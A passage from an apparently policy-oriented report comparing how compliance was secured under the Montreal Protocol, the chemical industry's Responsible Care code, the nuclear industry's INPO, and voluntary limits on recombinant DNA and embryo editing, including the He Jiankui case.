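This advantage alone cannot have been enough, since DuPont had found substitutes years earlier and shelved them. A company that gave up cheap CFCs on its own would have lost its customers to competitors, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Most likely, the ozone hole made American regulation probable, the prospect of regulation made a treaty attractive, and the substitutes made it possible to profit from one. Maxwell and Briscoe also conclude that political values, scientific knowledge and economic incentives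 were all necessary.

DuPont did not get everything it hoped for. Electronics firms switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions instead of buying a new chemical. Congress taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs and restricted HCFCs, a group of substitutes that still damage ozone, though less than CFCs do.

The treaty also led to the development of new substitutes. Dugoua compared research on CFC substitutes before and after the 1987 signing. By the more cautious of two estimates, patents increased by about 135 per cent and scientific articles by about 180 per cent. The growth came after a delay, which suggests that companies had not merely been hiding finished inventions until governments acted. If they had been, patents should have jumped once, immediately after the signing.

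### What the treaty required

The original 1987 treaty required richer countries to freeze their CFC use at the 1986 level, then halve it in stages by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. A two-thirds majority can speed up the cuts for any chemical already on the treaty's list, and the decision also binds members that voted against it.

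The treaty limits consumption as well as production. It defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country could not meet its target by closing its factories and buying CFCs abroad. The cuts are also permanent. In Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009), the economist Scott Barrett argues that this permanence gave companies a reason to invest in replacements, since demand for the old chemicals would not return. A panel that includes industry experts advises the parties on which substitutes work. Each successful substitute made further cuts possible, which created a market for more substitutes.

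The trade rules in *Article 4*, from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), required members to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty in January 1990. Members later had to stop exporting CFCs to those countries and stop importing products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from them. Negotiators also considered banning goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained them, such as circuit boards, and dropped the idea as unworkable.

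In 1990 the parties added a fund, financed by the richer countries, to cover developing countries' extra costs of switching away from ozone-depleting chemicals. Barrett counts $2.27 billion in contributions by July 2007.

The parties set up a committee of ten states to deal with members that fell behind. Any member can report another, and a government in difficulty can report itself. The committee usually proposes a timetable for returning to compliance and help with money or technology. If that fails, the full meeting of the parties can issue a caution or suspend privileges under the treaty, including trade in the controlled chemicals. Victor (2000), in *Enforcing International Law*, considers the procedure weak. The parties designed it after they had agreed to most of the cuts, and those that feared punishment would accept only a lenient one.

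### How the trade ban and the fund changed the choice

Suppose a developing country would spend an extra $60 million a year on substitutes if it joined, and that its own cuts would bring it $10 million in better health. Everyone else's cuts protect it whether or not it joins, so joining makes it $50 million worse off. Suppose also that all its trading partners are members, and that being shut out of their markets would cost it $40 million. The fund, if there is one, pays it $50 million. The table gives its gain or loss in millions of dollars.

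| | Join | Stay out |
|---|---|---|
| **No trade ban, no fund** | −50 | 0 |
| **Trade ban only** | −50 | −40 |
| **Fund only** | 0 | 0 |
| **Trade ban and fund** | 0 | −40 |

With neither the ban nor the fund, the country does better by free riding. The ban alone hurts the country but does not get it to join. The fund alone gives it no reason to prefer joining. With both, it loses nothing by joining and $40 million by staying out. Barrett explains the treaty in the same way, with the money ensuring that poorer countries don't lose by joining and the ban making them worse off if they stay out.

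Whether the country should join depends on how many others have joined, because members must also give up trade with outsiders. If *s* is the share of the country's trade that is with members, staying out costs it 40*s*. With the fund, joining costs it 40(1 − *s*), so joining is cheaper once *s* passes one half. Without the fund, joining costs 50 + 40(1 − *s*), so staying out is cheaper even when every trading partner is a member.

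Under such a design, every state may wait for the others to join first. The treaty reduced this risk by taking effect only after at least 11 states, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, cite a study by Wagner which found that early joiners did cause others to join. They also tested the idea in a laboratory, where groups voted on whether to link trade to a common benefit. When one player's vote was enough to impose the link, groups tried linking more often but also failed to cooperate more often. Groups did better overall when the link required a majority large enough to make joining worthwhile for everyone else.

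A threat to cut off trade works only if others believe it. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Barrett argues that members of the ozone treaty had their own reason to carry out this threat, because without a trade ban CFC production would have moved to countries outside the treaty. By contrast, sanctions over nuclear weapons usually harm the states that impose them to some extent, and a few reluctant governments can delay them.

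India was planning to expand its CFC industry and at first refused to join. It signed in 1992, as its potential export market shrank and the fund offered payments, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. China had joined the year before. Barrett says members never had to impose the trade restrictions, but India's case suggests that markets were already closing by 1992.

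Not every member needed such pressure. The EPA estimated in the 1980s that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion over the long run and bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits, even if no other country acted. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2011), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein attributes American support for the treaty to this kind of comparison. In a reply, Daniel Magraw doubts that cost-benefit analysis is reliable. If Sunstein is right, the United States is an example of the selection effect, and the treaty's contribution is clearer in countries such as India.

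### Smuggling in the 1990s

The first serious cheating came from traders. American production of CFCs for most uses ended in 1995, but tens of millions of cars still needed them as coolant, and the federal tax on them had reached $5.35 a pound. Factories in Russia, China and India were still making CFCs for a dollar or two a pound. The price gap was a by-product of the treaty's concessions, which allowed developing countries to produce CFCs until 2010.

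Smuggling CFCs was profitable because the gain exceeded the expected penalty. Smugglers labelled new CFCs as recycled ones, which were legal to import, or declared them as cargo in transit to Latin America. By the mid-1990s, customs officers in Miami ranked the trade second only to cocaine in value. Estimates of the worldwide trade range from 16,000 to 38,000 tonnes a year.

American prosecutors convicted dozens of smugglers, and in 1997 the parties agreed that every member must license imports and exports, a duty that the WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer* describes. Demand also fell as people scrapped old cars. Even the highest estimate of the amount smuggled is less than 4 per cent of what the world used in 1986. Since the damage depends on the total released, smuggling undid only a small part of the treaty's benefit.

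The same incentive arises whenever a new chemical is controlled. In *HFC Smuggling*, Welch expected an illicit trade in hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many uses. HFCs do not harm ozone but warm the climate, and the parties agreed in the 2016 Kigali Amendment to reduce them.

### How Russia came back into compliance

Russia inherited most of the Soviet CFC industry and a collapsing economy. In 1995 it told the other parties it would miss the 1996 deadline. That December they recommended financial help, on condition that Russia reported its progress, and asked it to export CFCs only to a few other former Soviet republics. Russia objected to the export limit but did not leave the treaty.

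The Global Environment Facility, an international fund separate from the treaty's own fund, paid for Russian companies to convert to other chemicals. In 1998 a group of richer governments pledged about $19 million more, through the World Bank, to close the factories that made CFCs. Production stopped by the end of 2000, almost five years late.

Victor concludes that Russia changed course because of large payments and threats of trade sanctions, which the treaty's own procedure could not provide. In his view, the procedure alone has dealt only with minor lapses. Chayes and Chayes would emphasise that Russia had announced its failure openly and lacked the money to convert its factories. Both the payments and the threats helped, but paying a government that has broken a rule may encourage others to wait for payment before complying.

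### The unexpected rise in CFC-11

By 2010 the world had reportedly stopped making CFCs for uses that release them into the air. Concentrations of CFC-11, long used to make foam, should have kept falling steadily. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent, and thought the likely cause was new, unreported production.

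*Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions and impacts on the ozone* tested whether the increase after 2012 had an innocent explanation, that old refrigerators and building foam were leaking faster. It modelled these old stocks and found that they could not account for the increase if countries had reported their production accurately.

Matthew Rigby and colleagues located much of the source in 2019. They combined air measurements, taken every few hours at island stations in South Korea and Japan, with models of the wind to work out where the gas had come from. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and the increase came mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. It accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise, and perhaps more. Nobody has located the rest, partly because no such stations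 cover large parts of the world. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* reports that eastern China also released unexpected amounts of two chemicals involved in making CFC-11, which suggests that factories there were producing it as well as using it.

Foam companies used CFC-11 illegally to save money. In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam companies, and 18 of them, in ten provinces, admitted using it. They said it cost less than the legal alternative and worked better. China was reducing its supply of that alternative, an HCFC, under the same treaty, which probably widened the price gap.

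The Chinese government inspected more than a thousand companies, closed some illegal producers and set up new testing laboratories. It reported finding only small quantities of CFC-11, far too little to explain the measurements. But in 2021 Montzka and colleagues reported that global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes, or 26 per cent, between 2018 and 2019, returning to roughly their 2008–2012 level. A companion study led by Sunyoung Park found that eastern China's emissions had also returned to their earlier level.

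The parties did not punish China, and exposure seems to have been enough to stop the violations. The government had signed the treaty and was not making money from CFC-11 itself, so it could shut down the violators without losing much. But the foam makers had used CFC-11 for about five years before anyone published evidence against them, and some of it is still in walls and refrigerators and will leak for decades.

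### HFC-23, measured against what governments report

Factories that make HCFC-22, a coolant and an ingredient of non-stick coatings, also produce HFC-23. Tonne for tonne, this greenhouse gas is more than 10,000 times as powerful as carbon dioxide. The factories can burn the HFC-23, but that costs money and earns nothing.

An earlier attempt to pay factories to destroy HFC-23, a byproduct of making the coolant HCFC-22, rewarded them for producing more of both. Under a UN climate scheme, factories earned credits for each tonne of HFC-23 they destroyed. Barrett cites Michael Wara's calculation that they could make almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the coolant. Paying only the real cost of destruction would have taken less than €100 million and saved €4.6 billion.

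From 2015, China and India, the main producers of HFC-23, ran their own programmes to destroy the gas. If their reports were right, world emissions should have fallen by 87 per cent between 2014 and 2017. Kieran Stanley and colleagues found in 2020 that emissions had instead risen to a record of about 15,900 tonnes in 2018. The rise broke no treaty rule at the time, because the Kigali Amendment's duty to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable began in 2020 and China joined only in 2021.

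The treaty's 2022 scientific assessment also estimated that emissions were well above what countries had reported. Ben Adam and colleagues found in 2024 that emissions had fallen from about 17,300 tonnes in 2019 to 14,000 in 2023, which was still about five times the amount reported for 2021. Factories may be venting gas that their governments believe they are burning, or making unreported HCFC-22.

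Air measurements show total CFC emissions, but establishing how much is illegal takes more work. The treaty lets companies make CFCs to use up in producing other chemicals, and some of these CFCs leak into the air. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* argues that inspectors need much better estimates of these permitted sources before they can recognise cheating.

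### Why ozone was easier than weapons

Substitutes mattered most, because they let companies and their customers give up CFCs and still get what they wanted from them. A refrigerator with a different coolant still keeps food cold. A government that wants a nuclear weapon to deter an attack has no such substitute, unless an ally offers to defend it.

The treaty's record with methyl bromide, a gas farmers use to kill pests in soil, supports this. Methyl bromide also damages ozone, and the same trade rules and fund apply to it. But strawberry and tomato growers in California and Florida said the alternatives worked poorly. In 2005, when richer countries were due to stop using the gas, the United States obtained exemptions for more than a third of its original use.

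Only a few companies had to agree to give up CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe count fewer than half a dozen major producers, and the largest could earn more from the substitutes than from CFCs. Barrett adds that ozone loss harms every country and that the substitutes cost little compared with the skin cancers they prevented. Keeping CFCs would not have helped any government dominate its neighbours.

The harm from ozone-depleting gases also builds slowly, and the gases leave a trace that outsiders can measure. Scientists on a Korean island could detect illegal production in China without entering a factory or asking permission, whereas a germ laboratory may release nothing that a distant station could detect. Five years of undetected foam-making set back the ozone layer's recovery only slightly, because the factories then stopped and their emissions added little to the gas already in the atmosphere.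 But a state that hides a weapons programme for that long may have a weapon by the time anyone objects.

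## Self-regulation in the chemical and nuclear power industries

Chemical makers gave up CFCs under a treaty that governments backed with trade bans and money. Two American industries instead wrote rules for themselves after disasters. Nuclear power companies did so after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, and chemical companies did so after gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, in December 1984 and killed thousands of people. Nuclear operators let visiting inspectors grade their plants, while chemical companies at first graded themselves.

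### What Responsible Care required

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990. Unless they lived near a plant, people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so an accident at a careless company also hurt the careful ones.

In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the trade group that also lobbied for the Chemical Weapons Convention, introduced a code called Responsible Care. The association had about 180 member companies, which made most of the country's chemicals and had to adopt the code to remain members. The code contained more than 100 management practices covering pollution, plant safety, workers' health, transport, customers' use of the chemicals, and relations with people living nearby.

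The practices described what a company should do but let each company set its own targets. Every member had to keep reducing its waste and emissions, for example, but the code did not specify by how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy this rule by redesigning its factories or by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the code, but it had expelled none for this when King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Punishing members is also risky for a trade association because American antitrust law limits agreements between competitors. Agreements among AI companies face the same difficulty.

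### Joining for cover, and shirking

King and Lenox describe two ways a code without penalties can fail. The companies with the most to hide may be the most eager to join, which economists call adverse selection. A heavy polluter can cite its membership when campaigners or courts pursue it, and outsiders cannot easily tell it from a clean member. Members may also adopt the code on paper and then do little, which economists call moral hazard because membership protects them from the consequences of their neglect.

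Expulsion can do little to prevent shirking if complying costs a company more than membership is worth. Suppose membership brings a company $2 million a year in goodwill and legal protection, and following the code costs $5 million. A member that complies loses $3 million, while one that shirks gains $2 million until the association expels it. Even certain expulsion would only reduce the company's gain to zero, so it would still rather shirk or leave than comply. If following the code costs only $1 million, the company does better by complying once the chance of being expelled for shirking exceeds one half.

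Other scholars expected the code to work without penalties. Chief executives of lagging companies might feel embarrassed in front of their peers, managers might come to believe in the code, and meetings could spread methods that cut both pollution and costs. If these scholars were right, members should have improved faster than non-members.

### What happened to pollution

King and Lenox tested this on about 1,500 chemical companies with 3,606 plants, using emissions the plants had to report to the government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was. For each branch of the industry and each year, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit, then measured how far each plant was above or below that level.

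Members' plants improved slightly more slowly than non-members' plants. At company level the gap was 0.045 a year, on a scale where companies' scores had a standard deviation of 0.8. The gap was statistically significant in the main analysis, but not when King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies. The second analysis had to rely on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox call the evidence for slower improvement weak, but they are more confident that membership did not speed up improvement.

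The industry's emissions fell by nearly half over the period. From 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, but members' rate rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn campaigners' and the public's attention to companies outside it.

The evidence that companies joined for cover is less direct. Members in 1990 polluted more than other companies of similar size in the same branches, and they were also larger, better known and more concentrated in chemicals. But many had belonged to the association before it had a code, so their pollution is weak evidence of why they accepted one. The companies that joined later are a better test, and they too polluted more than those that stayed out. So did the companies that left, which does not fit a simple explanation of polluters joining for cover. Members may also have reported their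 emissions more carefully, which would exaggerate the difference between them and other companies.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, found a larger effect in 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the code. All plants together were cutting pollution by about 4 per cent a year, so the gap equalled nearly four years of progress. To separate the code's effect from existing differences between companies that joined and those that didn't, they used factors that made joining more likely but should not have directly affected a plant's pollution, such as whether the company had belonged to the association before the code existed. The estimate would be wrong if long-standing members differed from other companies in some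 unmeasured way that affected their later pollution.

Both studies cover the years before the association required outside auditors. Both found that the code did not reduce members' pollution, but their findings differ on how much harm it did, if any.

### Accidents, outside auditors and share prices

The same two economists got a much more favourable result on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69.3 per cent. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the code, the estimate was only 0.66 accidents.

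The study also estimates that membership prevented 5.75 accidents a year per 100 plants among a narrower group of accidents, those caused by process failures such as explosions or linked to breaches of the code. This larger figure looks unreliable. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a set of slides on the research by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, counts this group as part of the total, and membership cannot have prevented more accidents in part of the total than in the whole unless it caused other kinds of accident. The slides also show that the main result is significant only at the 10 per cent level, the loosest test in common use. Before any adjustment, members' plants had more accidents than other plants, about 1.6 a year per 100 compared with 1.1.

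A code might still reduce accidents but not pollution, for good reasons. A company that prevents an explosion saves on insurance and compensation, and it can often do so at little cost by making its managers more attentive. Workers also have an interest in their own safety. Cutting pollution may require new equipment, and a company often gains nothing from reducing emissions that are legal. The code may therefore have worked best where following it already saved companies money.

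In 2005 the association made members hire outside auditors, which should have made shirking harder. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared changes in accidents at 1,136 members' and non-members' plants between 1996 and 2010, and found no statistically significant effect. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a small benefit. The auditors also certified a company's system for managing safety, which is easier to check than whether the company follows it.

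The code did help companies with the problem that had led them to create it. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) examined how 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 affected the share prices of other companies in the same branch of the industry. Before Bhopal, an average accident cut those prices by about 0.3 per cent over five days, after adjusting for market-wide movements. The loss was about 1.1 per cent between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and negligible once Responsible Care had started.

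Barnett and King think openness was the likely cause of the protection, because members had given thousands of plant tours and talked to local officials. They did not measure these contacts directly. Fading memories of Bhopal or the new rules on chemical accidents that Congress passed in 1990 could also have calmed investors, but neither explains why the protection appeared when the accident was at a member's plant.

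Non-members gained as much from this protection as members did, so a company could free ride on the code by not joining. Enough companies joined anyway to keep it going. Their membership improved the industry's shared reputation, which a trade association can do through advertising and plant tours even if its members pollute as much as before. Barnett and King add that after 2000 the association's new leaders disciplined some members for lax behaviour.

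### Inspectors from other nuclear plants

Nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island. A presidential commission had recommended that the industry set and police its own safety standards. The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) comes from a remark by the institute's founding chairman that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." Another accident at any plant could have turned the public against every reactor in the country.

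Reactor owners also had money at stake. Under American law, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute. Owners must also carry insurance, and the blogger Jack Devanney, a harsh critic of government nuclear regulation, writes that it would be nearly impossible to insure a plant outside INPO. If he is right, expulsion from INPO could stop a plant from operating, which makes it a far more serious threat than expulsion from Responsible Care was.

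INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. In early 2011, this covered 104 reactors at 66 sites, run by 26 companies, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. The teams include staff on loan from other plants, who can recognize good control-room work and know where a tired crew is likely to cut corners. They watch operators at work, compare the plant with INPO's standards and report directly to the company's chief executive.

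The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gives each plant a numerical grade. Chief executives hear one another's grades at a yearly conference, which CSIS slides say all of them attend. A failing grade can embarrass an executive in front of peers who may share the cost of an accident at that plant. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, also lists insurance rates among the pressures on members, so a poor grade can cost a company money.

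INPO keeps its reports from the public. This makes it easier for staff to admit mistakes and for inspectors to be blunt, but people who live near a reactor cannot find out what the inspectors thought of it. INPO cannot close a plant, but the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), can. King and Lenox report that INPO twice chose to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

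### Peach Bottom

The Philadelphia Electric Company, which owned two working reactors at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, did not respond adequately to INPO's criticism. In December 1985 an INPO study found that performance at the plant was still declining, according to the *Peach Bottom Chronology* by Three Mile Island Alert, a group critical of the industry. The next month INPO's president, Zack Pate, told the company's chairman that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low".

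On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators were sleeping on duty in the control room. INPO had correctly identified the plant as badly run, but in 15 months neither its inspectors nor the disapproval of other companies had fixed the problems.

INPO had more influence once the reactors were idle. In its next report, it called Peach Bottom "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", and Pate blamed a major breakdown in management. The company's president, John Austin, resigned on 3 February 1988, after that report (Three Mile Island Alert, 2019). The plant stayed closed until 1989.

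Rees considers INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents, but he also stresses the role of the NRC, which he calls the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The Peach Bottom case supports both points. The shutdown cost the company far more than a bad grade had, and INPO's criticism then helped to remove the managers responsible. If the company had received only the private warnings of 1986, the same managers might have kept running the plant.

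The regulator was not always so forceful. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the commission had given in to industry pressure and essentially left the industry to regulate itself. The Peach Bottom order came that same year, so the NRC could be passive about safety improvements in general and still close a plant because its operators were sleeping on duty.

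### Davis-Besse and Fukushima

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole almost all the way through the reactor vessel's steel lid, which was more than 15 centimetres thick. Only a stainless steel lining about a centimetre thick still held back the high-pressure water inside. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have started to lose its cooling water.

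The acid had been eating the steel for several years, and INPO's teams had visited during that time without finding the damage. The owner, FirstEnergy, had put off a proper inspection of the lid to keep the reactor running. The NRC had considered ordering a shutdown by the end of 2001, because similar plants had developed cracks, but let Davis-Besse run until February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a wish to save the company money had strongly influenced this decision.

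Two layers of oversight offer less protection when both fail for the same reason. INPO and the NRC both relied partly on what FirstEnergy told them, and the company had given the NRC false information about its earlier inspections. FirstEnergy later paid the government more than $33 million in fines and other penalties, and the plant stayed shut for two years. INPO responded with *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*, which its staff wrote with an industry advisory group. But such guidance depends on managers' willingness to follow it when a shutdown would be expensive.

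After an accident at a fuel factory in Tokaimura killed two workers in 1999, Japan's nuclear companies created a body to review one another's plants. In 2005 they reorganised it as the Japan Nuclear Technology Institute, partly on INPO's model, but it had much less influence over company leaders than INPO did. The government regulator was also weak, because it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

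In 2008 engineers at the Tokyo Electric Power Company calculated that a tsunami at its Fukushima Daiichi plant could reach more than 15 metres, nearly three times the height the plant could withstand. Managers asked for more study and did not build new defences. In March 2011 a tsunami of about 14 metres flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down. A parliamentary inquiry blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and the company. In 2012 the industry replaced its institute with one meant to be more independent.

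A stronger Japanese institute might not have prevented the disaster. Inspectors like INPO's mainly watch how people run and maintain a plant, while the regulator and the plant's designers decide how high its sea wall should be. But chief executives who expected to suffer for one another's mistakes would have had good reason to ask about the wall.

### Whether INPO made reactors safer

American nuclear plants improved after 1979. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes the presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which found that automatic emergency shutdowns had fallen significantly in 30 years and that a collective measure of radiation had dropped to about a sixth of its 1980s level. The commission gave INPO part of the credit.

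How much INPO contributed is unknown. Over the same years, the NRC tightened its rules, operators gained experience, and the Chernobyl accident in 1986 frightened operators everywhere. From the 1990s, competition in electricity markets also made it more expensive to have a reactor out of action. Researchers could compare chemical companies inside and outside Responsible Care, but they can't do the same for INPO because every American company that operates a nuclear power plant belongs to it.

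Researchers could test whether plants improved more after a bad grade than other struggling plants did, but the grades are confidential. Much of the praise for INPO comes from the industry and from former INPO executives. They know INPO best, but they have a reason to defend an arrangement that spares the industry some government inspection.

The NRC and INPO now work closely. Both prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), which explains American nuclear safety to other governments. The NRC's chair, David Wright, appeared at INPO's conference of chief executives in November 2025, according to Nuclear News' *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). Close contact helps the NRC understand what INPO's inspectors know, but it may make the NRC slower to contradict them.

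### What could explain the difference

The two codes differed in many ways.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| **Members** | About 180 companies | Fewer than 30 today |
| **Who assessed a member** | The member itself | Visiting inspectors |
| **Result of a poor assessment** | Offers of help and mild pressure | Pressure from other chief executives, dearer insurance |
| **Competition between members** | Often direct | Little in the 1980s |
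| **Lobbying** | By the same association | By other organisations |
| **Government power** | Left some emissions unregulated | Could close a plant |

King and Lenox give the most importance to penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and gain nothing by protecting it. INPO's inspectors had the knowledge, and the NRC had the power to punish. Responsible Care had neither in its first decade. The chemical industry's association was unlikely to catch a company that did little, and the government could not punish a company for polluting within the law.

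Competition probably mattered as well. In the 1980s most American nuclear operators were local monopolies, and state officials usually let them recover their costs from customers, so the operators could spend money on safety and share what they learned without losing business to one another. A chemical company that spent more on cutting pollution might have had to raise its prices while a competitor did not.

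Safety also contributed more to profit in nuclear power than in the chemical industry. A well-maintained reactor breaks down less often and so produces more electricity to sell, whereas a chemical plant can run profitably for years while releasing toxic waste. If this was the main reason INPO succeeded, similar inspections and grades would achieve much less in an industry where the dangerous activity is the source of profit.

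With only two cases and at least half a dozen differences between them, nobody can tell which difference mattered most. The contrast in results may also be smaller than it looks, because researchers judged Responsible Care mainly by lawful pollution, while INPO's admirers point to shutdowns and radiation. Responsible Care may have had some success in reducing accidents, which are closer to INPO's concerns. And if most of the improvement in the nuclear industry came from better rules and longer experience, it would be hard to credit INPO's design.

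Comparing a single industry before and after a change holds more of these differences constant. When chemical companies had to bring in auditors in 2005, accidents did not measurably fall, which suggests that outside checks achieve little when a poor result has few consequences. Peach Bottom's operator did not respond adequately to INPO's warnings until the NRC closed the plant. The Deepwater Horizon commission considered a body like INPO for oil drilling, but its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said that any such body would have to supplement strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010). In 2011 the oil industry created a safety centre inside the American Petroleum Institute, its main lobbying group, although the commission had advised keeping the two apart.

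## Voluntary limits on gene editing and DNA sales

The chemical and nuclear industries wrote their codes after disasters, but in 1974 biologists paused some of their own experiments before the work had hurt anyone. As far as anyone knows, they all complied. Limits on editing human embryos and selling synthetic DNA have faced a harder test because more people can do the work and some expect to profit from it.

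### The 1974 pause

By 1973 researchers could join a gene from one organism to a small ring of DNA and put it into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. This technique, called recombinant DNA, worried some of the people using it. Their usual laboratory bacterium was related to one that lives in the human gut, so a strain carrying genes from a tumour virus might conceivably spread cancer.

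In April 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg gathered a small group of scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They wrote an open letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off the experiments they thought most dangerous. According to TIME's *Doomsday*, these were experiments with animal tumour viruses and those that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested when the letter appeared that July, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as "universally observed". Because nobody was inspecting laboratories, this shows only that no breach came to light.

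In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced the pause with precautions that depended on each experiment's risk. Researchers could resume most experiments if they used weakened bacteria and secure laboratories, but a few remained off limits.

The pause was fairly easy to keep. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, their leaders mostly knew one another, and most depended on the same public funders. Scientists also get credit for a discovery only by publishing it, and publishing would have revealed that they had broken the pause. The pause lasted only about seven months, so nobody fell far behind by waiting.

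There was little commercial investment in the field at the time of the pause. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and one of the inventors, Herbert Boyer, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The pause therefore never had to restrain companies whose investors were waiting for a product.

### Grants as a penalty

In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar recommendations into conditions for its grants. Scientists funded by other sources did not have to follow them.

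NIH enforced the conditions unevenly. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing a Harvard group to copy the rat insulin gene and used a ring of DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The team, which said it had destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material, published first. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for an American inquiry into human cloning, also examines a case at Harvard, where NIH barred medical school professor Charles Thomas from spending his grant on recombinant DNA because he had not filed a required safety agreement. According to *NIH Withholds DNA Research Funds* (1977), NIH noticed the omission only after a campaign group, the Environmental Defense Fund, asked it to investigate his work.

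Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), committed a more serious breach. He hoped to cure an inherited anaemia by putting working genes into patients' bone marrow cells. In the summer of 1980 he tried this on one patient in Israel and another in Italy, without permission from UCLA or NIH. The treatment did not help either patient. *GAB Decision 340*, a ruling by the US health department's grant appeals board, concerns the finding that he had violated both the NIH guidelines and the federal rules protecting people in research. The government withheld $162,283 in funding, and Cline gave up his post as head of a division at UCLA.

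Cline could be penalized even though he had gone abroad, because his job and grants were in the United States. The penalty would have mattered much less to a doctor with private backers.

### He Jiankui and the edited babies

Cline altered bone marrow cells, so his patients would not have passed any mistake on to their children. Editing an embryo can change every cell in the future child, including the eggs or sperm, so later generations can inherit a mistake.

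In 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington issued a non-binding statement that it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos for reproduction until the technique was safe and society broadly agreed to it. Many countries had laws on the subject, but China relied mainly on a 2003 health ministry rule that barred fertility clinics from altering embryos' genes and carried no criminal penalty. In 2017 the American national academies of science and medicine weakened the norm somewhat by concluding that trials might one day be acceptable under strict conditions.

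In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, revealed that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. A third child with edited genes was born in 2019. He had tried to make the children resistant to HIV, which their fathers carried. Fertility doctors could already prevent fathers from passing on the virus by washing their sperm, so the children bore the risks of editing for little benefit. Hunt (2026) notes in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* that in several studies CRISPR caused large unintended changes in embryos, possibly including the loss of a whole chromosome.

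Several American scientists had known of the plan. The Nobel laureate Craig Mello learned of a pregnancy in April 2018 and replied that he disapproved. Stanford University later cleared three of its researchers who had been in contact with He Jiankui, and said they had raised concerns with him. None of these scientists alerted the public, and no international body existed to receive such a report. In 1974 disapproval from colleagues had been enough to hold back research, but those colleagues shared funders and had agreed on what to stop.

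He Jiankui said he wanted to spare families HIV and the stigma that comes with it. The Chinese court that tried him found that he sought fame and profit. *Science* reported in 2019 that he had also discussed opening a clinic for medical tourists on the island of Hainan. These motives are compatible, and none of them required lasting secrecy. A scientist who wants fame for doing something first has to announce it, so others were bound to find out, but only after the children existed.

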